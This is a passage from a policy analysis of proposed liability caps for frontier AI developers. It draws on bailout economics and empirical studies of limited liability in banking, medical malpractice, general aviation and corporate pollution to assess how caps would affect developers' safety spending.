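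| Google, Microsoft and Meta, each | trillions of dollars | probably hundreds of billions | probably $80 billion or more |

The SpaceX market value comes from finanzen.at's *SpaceX’s AI Unit Brought In More Revenue Than Starlink Last Quarter* (2026). The recovery figures are estimates from incomplete accounts, and OpenAI's is an upper limit because its suppliers would also have claims. Even so, a $20 billion cap would make a difference to OpenAI unless victims could recover less than a third of its estimated cash.

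At these sums, a $20 billion cap would affect safety spending at all six companies. If OpenAI could pay $67 billion, the cap would lead it to drop measures that cost between $0.1 billion and about $0.33 billion a year and are as effective as the one in the example. If Anthropic could pay the top of its range, the upper limit would be nearly $1.2 billion. Under strict liability, a developer able to pay more than $300 billion, as Google or Microsoft may be, would fund even the $1.5 billion program without the cap, but not with it. Under negligence, the threshold is $150 billion, which is within Anthropic's range, but this applies only if a court would treat the program as reasonable care.

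These sums also change quickly. Trout put Anthropic's entire value in 2025 at about $60 billion. A cap at that level would have looked harmless then, since the company could hardly have paid more. By September 2026, it would have been less than half of Anthropic's cash. A statute that fixes a cap in dollars can therefore start to shield a growing developer within a year or two, even if its drafters did not intend it to.

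### Trout's change of mind

In 2025 Trout went back to the premise that developers could not pay, and tested it firm by firm. He asked whether each could survive a sudden liability of about $20 billion. He chose that amount because he judged it to be the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. (This is also awkward for his earlier proposal, because it leaves a long way to go to a $200 billion cap.)

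He found it extremely unlikely that Google, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail to pay, but thought smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably would. He placed Anthropic and OpenAI in between, because their survival depended on whether frightened investors would put in more money. He thought xAI was more likely to be able to pay than its revenue suggested, because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it.

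Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the main distortion in the industry. He says this surprised him, and it contradicts his papers from the year before. He now gives more weight to the race for market share and to safety research whose benefits go to rivals. He also points to founders' overconfidence and to the damage one firm's disaster would do to every firm's reputation.

The finding undercuts the case for a low cap. If the main developers can pay $20 billion, a $20 billion cap takes money from victims whenever the harm is greater. The point is stronger now that Anthropic could pay that sum from cash several times over. But the test is of little use for judging a $500 billion catastrophe, where a company that can pay $20 billion may still leave most victims with nothing.

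Trout also asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He thinks they would not, and takes this as a sign that other forces influence them more than judgment-proofness does.

He may be right about the two men, but the accident model predicts much the same answer. Putting another $20 billion at risk makes a program that halves a 1% chance of an accident worth only $0.1 billion a year more to the firm. With another $80 billion at risk, the program is worth $0.4 billion a year more. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and neither sum would do much to change the decisions of leaders at a company that size. Putting hundreds of billions at risk might, but the thought experiment doesn't consider amounts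 that large.

Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could gain from laws requiring developers to buy insurance. According to a note in Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, he finished the research before joining the company, which did not fund it. His change of mind doesn't obviously serve his employer, since inability to pay is the textbook reason for compulsory insurance, though he still favors a mandate on other grounds.

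### Assets that victims cannot reach

A company can limit its losses by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets, because the parent usually loses only what it invested. If Google released a model through a subsidiary that held $5 billion, and the courts respected the separation, the safety program would be worth $25 million a year to the group. A $20 billion cap would not change that amount, so the defenders' reply would hold even for one of the richest companies in the world.

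In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for this behavior in American industries that exposed workers to substances that cause disease many years later. They found that small companies had multiplied where the hazard was greater, and took this as a sign that businesses were moving dangerous work to firms too small to pay. Trout counts the study as strong evidence that limited assets change behavior. But it is indirect evidence that large companies were shielding themselves, because a count of small firms cannot show who set them up or why.

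Frontier AI is harder to separate in this way. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of computing and staff, and if the parent's own engineers make the safety decisions, victims can try to sue the parent for its own negligence. They can also ask a court to ignore the separation between the two companies, although American courts rarely do. To guard against these claims, the parent would have to give the subsidiary independent control of the parent's most valuable product, which most developers would probably dislike.

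Leasing is more common, and it keeps assets out of victims' reach without a subsidiary. *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (Pau and Weinberg, 2026) reports that some of xAI's chips came through a lease deal with the investment firm Valor Equity Partners that SpaceX recorded as $4.5 billion of debt. SpaceX later agreed to a $40 billion lease of chips and servers with Apollo, another investment firm. Developers have ordinary financial reasons for such deals, and nothing suggests that they made them to avoid damages. But if a lessor owns the chips, victims cannot have them sold to pay their claims.

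Victims may be unable to collect damages from foreign developers. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that a judgment is hard to enforce against a company with few assets in the country where the harm happened, and suggests treaties under which each country's courts would enforce the other's awards. Without such a treaty, neither a cap nor unlimited liability under American law would make much difference to a company with few American assets.

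If lawmakers find that developers are hiding assets, they can make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. A cap would do the opposite by openly guaranteeing every developer the protection that a subsidiary provides only if the courts uphold it.

### When the developer alone is liable

The defenders compare a cap with what one developer could pay, but victims can sometimes recover from other defendants too. A business that ran the model carelessly may also be liable, as may others whose carelessness contributed to the harm. Trout's 2024 proposal would end those claims by making only the developer liable, much as the nuclear regime concentrates payment on the plant operator.

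Suppose a start-up that could pay $10 billion builds a model, and a large company that could pay $100 billion runs it. The model causes a $500 billion catastrophe, and a court finds both companies at fault. If each is liable for the whole loss, victims can collect $110 billion. If only the start-up is liable, with a $20 billion cap and no insurance, they can collect $10 billion. They lose the other $100 billion because the rule that accompanies the cap exempts the large company. The cap itself doesn't reduce what they collect, since it is twice what the start-up could pay.

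Making the developer alone liable also changes what the operator does. Suppose the operator could halve the 1% chance of catastrophe by monitoring its agents more closely. While the operator is liable, closer monitoring saves it up to $0.5 billion a year in expected damages. Once only the developer is liable, it saves the operator nothing in damages.

Trout defends exclusive liability partly because he thinks developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, increasingly so as models act with less human direction. He adds that it reduces litigation and lets insurers offer more cover, because one accident then produces fewer claims against them. The first argument is reasonable when only the developer could have found the flaw, but weaker when a customer has given an agent access to a power grid. Exclusive liability also does not require a cap. The ARCH Act would exempt independent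 deployers and cloud providers but leave the developer's damages unlimited.

Friedman agrees with the defenders of caps that no single firm could pay for a large enough catastrophe, but he would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one could not. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from inputs such as its computing power and AI revenue. In the running example, the responsible firm would pay its $100 billion and its rivals would pay the other $400 billion, which the six large developers might just manage between them.

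The plan would compensate victims far better than a cap, but the responsible firm would still lose only $100 billion, so it would have no more reason of its own to buy the safety program. Friedman relies on the firm's rivals to watch it and press it to be careful. They would have a motive, but it isn't clear that they could see enough of its unreleased work to do this well.

The rivals' ability to pay also depends partly on Anthropic. Google holds a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. A customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026). A catastrophe that bankrupted Anthropic would leave Google and SpaceX with less money when the plan required them to pay.

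## Expected bailouts as an unwritten cap

If a catastrophe bankrupted Anthropic, the government might pay the victims' claims and keep the company in business. A developer that expects such help has less to lose from a catastrophe, even though no law caps its liability. Economists call this expectation an implicit guarantee and have studied it mostly in banking, where governments have often rescued failing firms.

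### How the guarantee works in banking

Before a crisis, a government wants banks to believe it will let them fail, because that belief makes them careful. Once a large bank is failing, though, its collapse could bring down other banks and cut off loans to healthy businesses, so a rescue usually looks less damaging. Banks foresee this, so they don't fully believe the threat.

Dam and Koetter (2011) model this as a game in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*. A bank chooses how much risk to take, luck determines whether it gets into trouble, and the regulator then decides whether to save it. Because the regulator moves last, it cannot commit to refusing a rescue. It can at most keep banks uncertain about which of them it would save. If P is the chance that a bank gets into trouble and π is the chance of a rescue when it does, the bank closes with probability P · (1 − π). If π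 is one half, a bank can double P and be no more likely to close than a bank with the original P and no chance of rescue.

Lenders also respond to expected bailouts. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing each year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it did. They need an extra percentage point of interest to break even. If they think the government would repay them in half of such failures, they need only half a point. If the bank then doubles its chance of failure, the extra interest rises to one point instead of two, so taking risks costs the bank less.

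Cheap borrowing also has an opposite effect, because it makes the bank more profitable and so gives its owners more to lose if it closes. Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger.

### What happened when guarantees changed

Germany's savings banks are mostly small lenders owned by local governments. The state guaranteed their debts until commercial banks complained of unfair competition and the European Union took the matter to court. A decision in July 2001 ended the guarantees, with a transition period until 2005. Because the change came from a legal dispute and not a banking crisis, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, could use it to study how the guarantees had affected lending.

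They had records of the savings banks and their business customers from 1996 to 2006. Their 2010 working paper reports that after the decision the average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health, improved by 7.5%, and the average loan shrank by 17.2%. The remaining borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more interest, although they were safer. The savings banks that had lent to the riskiest customers changed the most. Bond investors also became a little warier of savings banks, raising the extra interest they demanded from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while it barely moved for other German banks.

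A group of 877 other German banks became riskier over the same years, which included a recession, so a general turn to caution probably doesn't explain the result. But Gropp and colleagues could not formally check whether this bank-wide measure of risk had followed parallel trends in the two groups before 2001.

*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* studied the same reform and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the savings banks' borrowing costs rose because of trouble at the Landesbanken, their larger regional partners, rather than because lenders were watching more closely. With less future profit to protect, the savings banks took more risk. The loan records and the larger change at riskier banks support Gropp and colleagues, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat their estimate as settled.

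The savings banks had a written guarantee, but most banks can only guess whether anyone would rescue them. The published version of Dam and Koetter's *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (2012) measures the effect of those guesses. It covers German banks from 1995 to 2006, when the banking associations' insurance funds put money into many that were failing. Comparing rescued banks with others would prove little, because rescued banks are already in trouble. Dam and Koetter instead used regional political factors that affect the chance of a rescue but, they argue, not how much risk a bank wants to take. Moving from a fairly low expectation of rescue to a fairly high one (two standard deviations) raised the chance of serious distress from 6.6% to 9.4%.

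The US Treasury invested $205 billion in banks during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, compared banks approved for this aid with similar banks that were rejected. According to their 2012 working paper, approved banks did not lend noticeably more, but they moved toward riskier mortgages, corporate loans and securities. Their default risk rose by 21.4% relative to the rejected banks.

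Some approved banks never took the money, yet their risk rose about as much as that of the banks that did. This suggests that banks took more risk because approval signalled that the government would stand behind them. The Treasury may instead have chosen banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to rule this out by matching banks on their finances and using the banks' links to politicians as a source of variation in approvals, and the results held. A later study by Del Viva and colleagues, covering 1980 to 2014, also found that bailouts encourage risk-taking, according to Esade's *Risky business*.

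### What regulators tried

After the crisis, regulators required banks to raise more of their funding from shareholders, who lose first when loans go bad. The largest banks also face a capital surcharge, an approach that Gropp and colleagues support. Such rules help a bank absorb losses, but the bank can respond by making riskier loans. Duchin and Sosyura found that the approved banks' ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6% relative to the others, even as their default risk increased, because the banks had moved into riskier assets within categories that the rules treated alike. A capital requirement for AI developers could fail in the same way if it did not depend on how dangerous their models were.

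Regulators also required the largest banks to write resolution plans, which set out how to close or sell a failing bank without a taxpayer rescue. This approach had mixed results in the bank failures of March 2023. The U.S. government guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, including those above the insurance limit, but the shareholders lost their investment and the top managers lost their jobs. Switzerland had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but chose instead to arrange a sale to UBS with public guarantees, and Credit Suisse's shareholders received about 3 billion francs. In both cases, governments still protected the creditors they felt they had to, but shareholders did badly.

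Day-to-day supervision can also help if it affects the people in charge. Dam and Koetter found in a working paper that measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissing them, weakened the link between expected rescue and risk. Penalties helped somewhat, but warnings and restrictions on the bank's business did not.

### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in a public interview that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. By then OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that Friar withdrew the remark the same day after an outcry, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

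David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the United States had at least five major frontier developers, and if one failed, others would take its place (Dataconomy, 2025). Unnamed officials added that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

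OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote. But he had recently told the economist Tyler Cowen on a podcast that once something is big enough, the federal government is in effect its insurer of last resort, as past financial crises had shown. PC Gamer quotes both remarks. A company can oppose bailouts and still expect one, and it is the expectation that affects its decisions about safety.

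In a January letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House in writing, nine days before Friar's interview, for grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing, including parts for the power grid that data centers need. She argued that Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but not for the industry. Sacks had not answered her letter of the previous November, which requested a commitment against a bailout. In that letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, she suggested that OpenAI might be tying itself to the government and the economy on purpose to make a rescue unavoidable.

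By June 2026, officials and companies were discussing whether AI firms should voluntarily give the government shares, with the returns going to the public, perhaps as payments to every household. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had first suggested the idea to President Trump in early 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would also give the public a share of the gains and let the government block harmful decisions by the companies. A public stake could make a bailout more likely, because the government would lose money whenever other shareholders did. The power to block a dangerous release would make a bailout less likely, if officials used it.

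These exchanges were mostly about debts and data centers, and a promise not to cover a company's bad investments is weak evidence of what the government would do after a disaster. In the American bank study, though, a sign of official support was enough to change behavior. Public refusals like Sacks's may therefore help, even though no later administration has to honor them.

### Whether a government would rescue an AI developer

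Trout sets out two conditions for a rescue. The catastrophe must be large enough to trigger an emergency government response, and the government must see the industry as too important to the economy or national security to let it collapse. He thinks the first condition holds until experts can rule out more of the catastrophes they warn about. He thinks the second is increasingly likely to hold because administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as critical.

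Sacks's argument is a good reply to the second condition when one company fails because of its own bad investments. Its customers can move to a rival, which bank customers cannot do if a panic spreads to every bank. Albergotti (2025) similarly says in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that the technology industry has no firms too big to fail. Investors' behavior in 2008 gives this some support. Hett and Schmidt found that the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns made investors less attentive to risk at financial firms, but found no comparable effect at other companies.

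But a catastrophe could hurt all the developers at once. Customers might lose trust in all similar models, and lenders might refuse to finance any of them. The losses could also reach the wider economy through debt. Warren's letter cites a report that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. So the claim that others would replace a failed developer is weakest for catastrophes, which matter most for liability.

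Trout notes, however, that the public may demand a crackdown after a serious accident, and he thinks a government is less likely to bail out an industry it is restricting. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. But the government also supplied money to compensate the victims and took control of Tokyo Electric Power, which owned the plant, so a crackdown and a rescue can happen together. An AI developer might likewise be barred from releasing new models and still receive public money if hospitals and banks depended on its existing ones.

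A rescue can take forms other than a payment to a bankrupt firm. Trout lists emergency services to contain the damage, relief for victims, and cheap loans or government contracts that help the industry recover. If a developer has already paid out everything it has, relief for the remaining victims saves it nothing, so expecting that relief does not make it less careful. But public money weakens the developer's incentive to be careful when it replaces money the developer would otherwise have lost. Trout's brief look at the Deepwater Horizon oil spill suggested that such help was limited there.

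### What an even chance of rescue does to safety spending

The developer in the running example could pay $100 billion after a $500 billion catastrophe. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the government would pay the claims and leave the company alone. Its expected loss from a catastrophe falls to $50 billion. The safety program is then worth $0.25 billion a year to the firm, half of what it was worth before. In general, a rescue expectation of π turns an exposure of K into (1 − π) · K, and the firm stops spending on safety where

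−p′(x) · (1 − π) · K = 1

Having already refused the $1.5 billion program, the firm drops equally effective measures that cost between $0.25 billion and $0.5 billion a year. The public's share of the expected harm rises from $4 billion to $4.5 billion a year.

A written cap of $50 billion would have the same effect on a firm that cares only about expected costs. A $20 billion cap would reduce its safety spending as much as a belief that rescue is 80% likely. Anyone who thinks rescue is less likely than that should therefore expect a $20 billion cap to weaken this firm's incentives more than the hope of a bailout does.

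An expected bailout acts like a liability cap only for catastrophes large enough to ruin the firm, because the government has little reason to rescue a company that can pay its own bills. If a firm could cover a $60 billion accident, it would probably have to pay the full amount, whereas a $20 billion cap would excuse it from two-thirds. An expected bailout therefore leaves the incentive to prevent moderate accidents mostly intact.

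An expected bailout can weaken a firm's incentive to limit the size of a disaster. The firm expects to pay $50 billion after a $500 billion catastrophe and $90 billion after a $90 billion one, so a measure that reduced the larger disaster to the smaller would raise the damages it pays by $40 billion. No sensible company would welcome the larger disaster, since it would also lose customers and perhaps its license to operate, but the expected bailout still weakens the case for paying for such a measure.

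### Saving the service without saving the shareholders

A government can keep an AI service running without protecting its owners. In 2009, the United States financed a new company that bought General Motors' main plants and brands out of bankruptcy. The old shareholders got almost nothing, but the factories kept making cars.

This should be easier with an AI developer than with a bank in one respect. A bank's depositors are both its customers and its creditors, so a government can hardly keep the bank's services going without paying them. An AI developer's customers mostly want continued access to the model, which a government could preserve without paying the developer's old debts. The model is a set of files that a new owner could run in the same data centers, some of which already belong to other companies.

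Staff are harder to transfer because engineers could leave for rivals during the bankruptcy. The country would keep their skills, but customers might lose the service. A sale could also take too long unless officials had prepared for it. The most likely buyers would be other large developers.

If the firm's owners expect to lose everything in any rescue, the safety program is again worth the full $0.5 billion a year to them, whether or not the government saves the service afterward. The moral hazard comes from expecting to keep their shares. Shareholders did keep them at many of the American banks that received public money in 2008. In the running example, the 50% should therefore be the chance of a rescue that spares the owners, which may be far lower than the chance of any rescue.

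Victims can still lose from a sale. After the General Motors bankruptcy, people injured in earlier accidents generally had to claim against what remained of the old company, because the new company had not taken on those claims. If a new owner bought a developer's models free of its debts, victims would get a share of the sale price but nothing from later profits.

### Written and unwritten caps compared

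| Arrangement | What the firm expects to lose in a catastrophe | Yearly value of the program to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no rescue expected | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 50% chance that government pays the claims and spares the owners | $50 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $50 billion cap | $50 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $20 billion cap | $20 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Certain rescue of the service, with owners losing everything | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |

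A written cap is certain, which helps insurers and investors but also lets the firm count on it when deciding how careful to be. An unwritten guarantee is less certain, so the firm keeps some of its incentive to be careful. But whether the firm is bailed out then depends on who is in office and how frightened the public is.

A cap doesn't remove the pressure for public money either. A firm with $100 billion would survive paying $20 billion, so the government wouldn't have to rescue it. But victims would be $480 billion short, more than if the firm had to pay everything it had. Congress would have to decide whether to help them, as it would after a nuclear accident whose damages exceeded the Price-Anderson total.

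Firms normally pay nothing under either an expected bailout or a liability cap for the risk they put on others. Officials can't charge for a guarantee that they deny giving, and a cap is free unless the legislature attaches a fee. When governments have charged for written guarantees, they have mostly set the price badly. Trout notes that the government used to charge nuclear plants for indemnity according to their power output, so a safer plant paid no less than a riskier one of the same size. He still credits that scheme, and a similar one for terrorism losses, with getting companies to carry more private insurance.

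In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout argues that because governments can't credibly refuse to help after a disaster, they should promise the help in writing and charge for it in advance. Developers would pay a fee based on the estimated risk of each training run. To get honest estimates, the government would survey experts, including the developers, and pay more for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

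In the running example, suppose the government promised to cover the $400 billion that the firm could not pay, and charged the firm a fee equal to the expected cost. The fee would be $4 billion a year without the safety program and $2 billion with it. The program would also save the firm $0.5 billion a year in its own expected damages. It would then be worth $2.5 billion a year to the firm, which is its full value to society, and the firm would buy it.

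This depends on a fee that falls when a firm becomes safer. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, but a fee based only on that would repeat the mistake of the nuclear scheme. He also says the survey method needs more testing. Still, his proposal answers the argument that a cap only formalizes what the government would do anyway. If the public is going to carry the risk, it can charge firms for doing so, and a cap without a fee gives up that payment.

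Legislators have to vote for a cap in public, so voters can see who supported it. Officials arrange bailouts in a few days, often with little debate, though they can demand shares in the company or the resignation of its managers in return. A cap imposes no such terms unless the statute includes them. A cap is also easier to undo than an expectation of rescue, because Congress can repeal it. To weaken the expectation, officials would have to convince developers that their owners would lose everything if the company failed, for instance by preparing to move its models and staff to a new company.

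## What happened to accidents where liability was limited

No frontier developer has yet worked under a statutory cap on catastrophic damages, so evidence on whether caps cause accidents has to come from other activities. Legislatures and courts have limited liability for doctors, aircraft makers, parent companies, bankers and oil drillers, and economists have studied what followed. Harm increased in some of these settings and fell in others.

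Most of the studies use difference-in-differences. They take the change in accidents where the law changed and subtract the change over the same years where it didn't. This works only if accidents would have changed by the same amount in both groups had the law stayed the same.

### Caps on malpractice damages

Nearly thirty American states cap damages for medical malpractice. The caps usually apply only to non-economic damages, meaning pain and suffering, so an injured patient can still recover medical bills and lost wages in full.

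*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) studied American births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their tort laws. It found that liability caps raised preventable complications of labor, such as excessive bleeding, by 6%, and Caesarean sections by about 5%. The rate of complications doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, didn't change, which suggests that the caps affected how carefully doctors worked. The newborns' health scores didn't change either.

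The rise in Caesareans contradicts the common assumption that fear of lawsuits makes doctors operate too often. Currie and MacLeod point out that a Caesarean pays roughly twice as much as a normal delivery and carries risks of its own, so a doctor who is less afraid of a lawsuit may do more of them.

They also checked this using the fact that when a court strikes down a cap, the ruling applies to injuries that happened while the cap was in force. A doctor who expects such a ruling therefore has reason to be careful while the cap is still in force. Caesareans fell in the year before courts struck down caps, but didn't change in the year before new caps took effect.

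The result on complications is less secure. It becomes much less precise without Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas, and the estimates for caps depend on controlling for other reforms that states often passed at the same time.

One of those reforms had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect all the damages from a hospital or doctor who was only slightly at fault. Some states limited this to defendants who bore at least half the blame. Preventable complications then fell by 13% and Caesareans by 7%, probably because doctors and hospitals now paid mainly for their own mistakes. This is awkward for the ARCH Act, which would apply joint and several liability to frontier developers. The rule protects victims when one developer can't pay, but it may also make what a developer owes depend less on how careful it was.

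*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) found that caps on malpractice damages made almost no difference to the quality of care. It used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. After a state adopted a cap, hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes rose by 0.8%, and injuries to mothers in childbirth fell by 2.2%, but neither change was statistically significant. Cancer screening hardly changed.

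But the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Frakes and Jena also measured preventable birth complications. They estimated a fall of 1.2% after a cap, or a rise of 4.2% once they controlled for other laws and for trends within each state. They could rule out a large effect but not a rise of 6.9%, so Currie and MacLeod's 6% is consistent with their data.

Other research is also divided. Frakes and Jena cite work by Lakdawalla and Seabury that found slightly lower death rates in counties where doctors faced more malpractice pressure, while studies of infant deaths mostly found no link. Iizuka found that caps on punitive damages increased birth complications but caps on pain-and-suffering damages did not, even though pain-and-suffering caps probably reduce what doctors owe by more.

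*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides the best recent evidence that caps do harm. It compares hospitals in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in other states. According to the abstract of the working paper, which Public Citizen reproduced, patient safety generally fell after the reforms. Relias Media reports that injuries rose but deaths did not, which fits Frakes and Jena's finding on deaths. The main weakness is that five states changed their laws within three years, so something else that happened in those states could explain part of the result. The measures also depend on how hospitals record injuries.

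Unlike AI developers, doctors pay almost none of the damages themselves. Currie and MacLeod note that claims seldom exceed a doctor's insurance, and that premiums depend on the doctor's specialty and area but not on past mistakes. Doctors mostly fear the lawsuit itself, which takes time and can ruin a reputation. A cap therefore affects them mainly by giving patients and their lawyers less reason to sue. Frakes and Jena (2015) add in a later draft that researchers haven't consistently found fewer lawsuits after caps. A cap would affect a developer much more directly if it had to pay damages from its own funds, so the malpractice studies probably understate the effect on such a firm.

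The level of the cap may matter too. The average cap in Currie and MacLeod's data was about $474,000, and they estimated that a cap of $1.6 million or more would have almost no effect on Caesareans. The estimate has weak statistical support, but it makes sense because a cap that high would reduce few awards.

Frakes and Jena found much larger effects when states changed the legal standard of care for doctors. Courts used to judge doctors by local custom, but many states switched to a national standard. Care improved substantially where it had been worse than the national average and didn't decline where it had been better. If AI developers respond in the same way, the standard of care could matter more than a cap on damages. But frontier AI has no established custom for a new standard to replace, and a national standard for doctors at least describes treatments that other doctors already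 know how to give.

### The aircraft makers' exemption

Defenders of limited liability can most easily cite a study of small private planes. Until 1994, an American manufacturer could be sued over any plane it had ever built, including planes from the 1930s. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes because of the lawsuits. Congress then passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most claims against manufacturers once a plane with fewer than 20 seats was 18 years old. The Act therefore shields manufacturers from these claims rather than capping the damages they owe.

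*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents fell when planes lost this protection. Tabarrok put the drop at about 13.6% in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper put it at 11%, or roughly 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year.

They attribute it to moral hazard among pilots and owners. If a pilot's family can sue the manufacturer after a crash, part of the loss falls on someone else. Without that right, the pilot has more reason to be careful. The working paper found that owners retired old planes sooner, with about 5% fewer in active use. It also found that they flew them much less at night, when crashes are more often fatal, and that pilots wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

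The evidence that the law reduced accidents is fairly strong. About 70% of the planes were already over 18 when it passed, so the limit on liability applied to them at once. It applied to the others when they reached 18, and a separate test of those planes also found a fall in accidents of about 11%. As a check, Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in an earlier year and found no fall. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 suggested a drop of 15%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

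However, the study can't show whether manufacturers became less careful about new planes once they knew their liability would end after 18 years, which is the effect that matters most for AI. Helland and Tabarrok chose old planes because a manufacturer could do little in 1994 to change how it had designed a plane in 1970. This let them measure the pilots' response while the manufacturers' care stayed fixed.

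Their model makes the difference clear. A crash costs L dollars, and the manufacturer pays a share s of it. Let a be the amount by which one more dollar of the pilot's care lowers the chance of a crash, and let m be the same for the manufacturer. The pilot stops spending where

a · (1 − s) · L = 1

and the manufacturer stops where

m · s · L = 1

For society, the pilot and the manufacturer should both keep adding precautions until a · L = 1 and m · L = 1. No manufacturer's share s between 0 and 1 achieves this. If a crash costs $1 million and the manufacturer pays 60% of it, the manufacturer acts as if a crash cost $600,000 and the pilot as if it cost $400,000. Lowering s makes the pilot more careful and the manufacturer less careful, so accidents may rise or fall.

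When an AI catastrophe hurts strangers who can do nothing to prevent it, limiting the developer's liability weakens its care without leading anyone else to take more. Most victims of an engineered pathogen are in this position. A hospital can partly protect itself against a cyberattack by keeping backups and installing security updates, but it already has good reason to do both.

### Tort reform and accidental deaths

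*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007), by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, compared rates of accidental death, excluding motor vehicle deaths, across American states from 1981 to 2000. States that capped pain-and-suffering damages or restricted product liability had fewer deaths afterward. Rubin and Shepherd estimated that all the tort reforms together, counting both good and bad effects, had saved more than 20,000 lives.

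They suggest two reasons. Lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people use more of them. And people who expect less compensation may take more care themselves, as the pilots did. But deaths rose where states let defendants deduct from damages what a victim's own insurance had paid.

The study's main weakness is that it relates broad laws to a broad outcome. Many accidental deaths are falls or drownings in which nobody would have been sued under either law. States also passed reforms in packages, and for political reasons that may be linked to changes in income, health care or drug use that directly affect deaths.

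The price argument resembles the usual objection that strict liability would keep useful AI models off the market. But any lives a cap saved this way would have to be weighed against any extra catastrophes it caused, and Rubin and Shepherd's data include no events on that scale.

### Parent companies and their subsidiaries' pollution

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a legal change that affected the safety of strangers, who could do little about it. American law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, which costs $43 million on average and sometimes billions. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, some federal appeals courts used to hold its parent company liable if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that the parent was liable only if it had directly operated the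 polluting plant.

This gave parent companies more protection in regions whose courts had been strict, and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two kinds of region, using data on nearly 7,000 parent companies. They controlled for differences between parents and between chemicals, so much of the comparison is between plants with the same owner.

Toxic releases to the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants over the next five years. The plants didn't produce more or hire more workers, but they made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production methods. Shares in the parent companies most exposed to the ruling rose by about 1% around the oral arguments, which suggests that investors thought the protection was valuable.

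Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution was concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries, as the accident model predicts. A subsidiary gains from extra protection for its parent only if it can't pay for its own clean-up, in which case it leaves the rest to the public. The rise was also larger where the parent was close to financial distress or where executives' pay rewarded risk-taking.

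This is probably the best single piece of evidence for critics of caps. Its main limitation is that it measures ordinary pollution, which companies release every year and report to the Environmental Protection Agency themselves, while a rare disaster may depend on different decisions. A plant manager can also see how much pollution a new machine prevents, but nobody can yet say with much confidence how much an AI safety measure lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

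The result also strengthens the concern that a rich developer might release models through a subsidiary with few assets. A study in the Strategic Management Journal provides similar evidence. It found that chemical companies had 39% more toxic emissions for each extra layer of subsidiaries, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is only a correlation, and companies with more layers may also be in dirtier lines of business.

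Uncapped liability can also fail to deter harm. Akey and Appel cite research by Shapira and Zingales, who argue that companies can know they are legally liable for pollution and still keep polluting. If the harm takes decades to appear, or a court may never trace it to the company, paying for it later can be cheaper than preventing it.

### New England bankers and their wives' property

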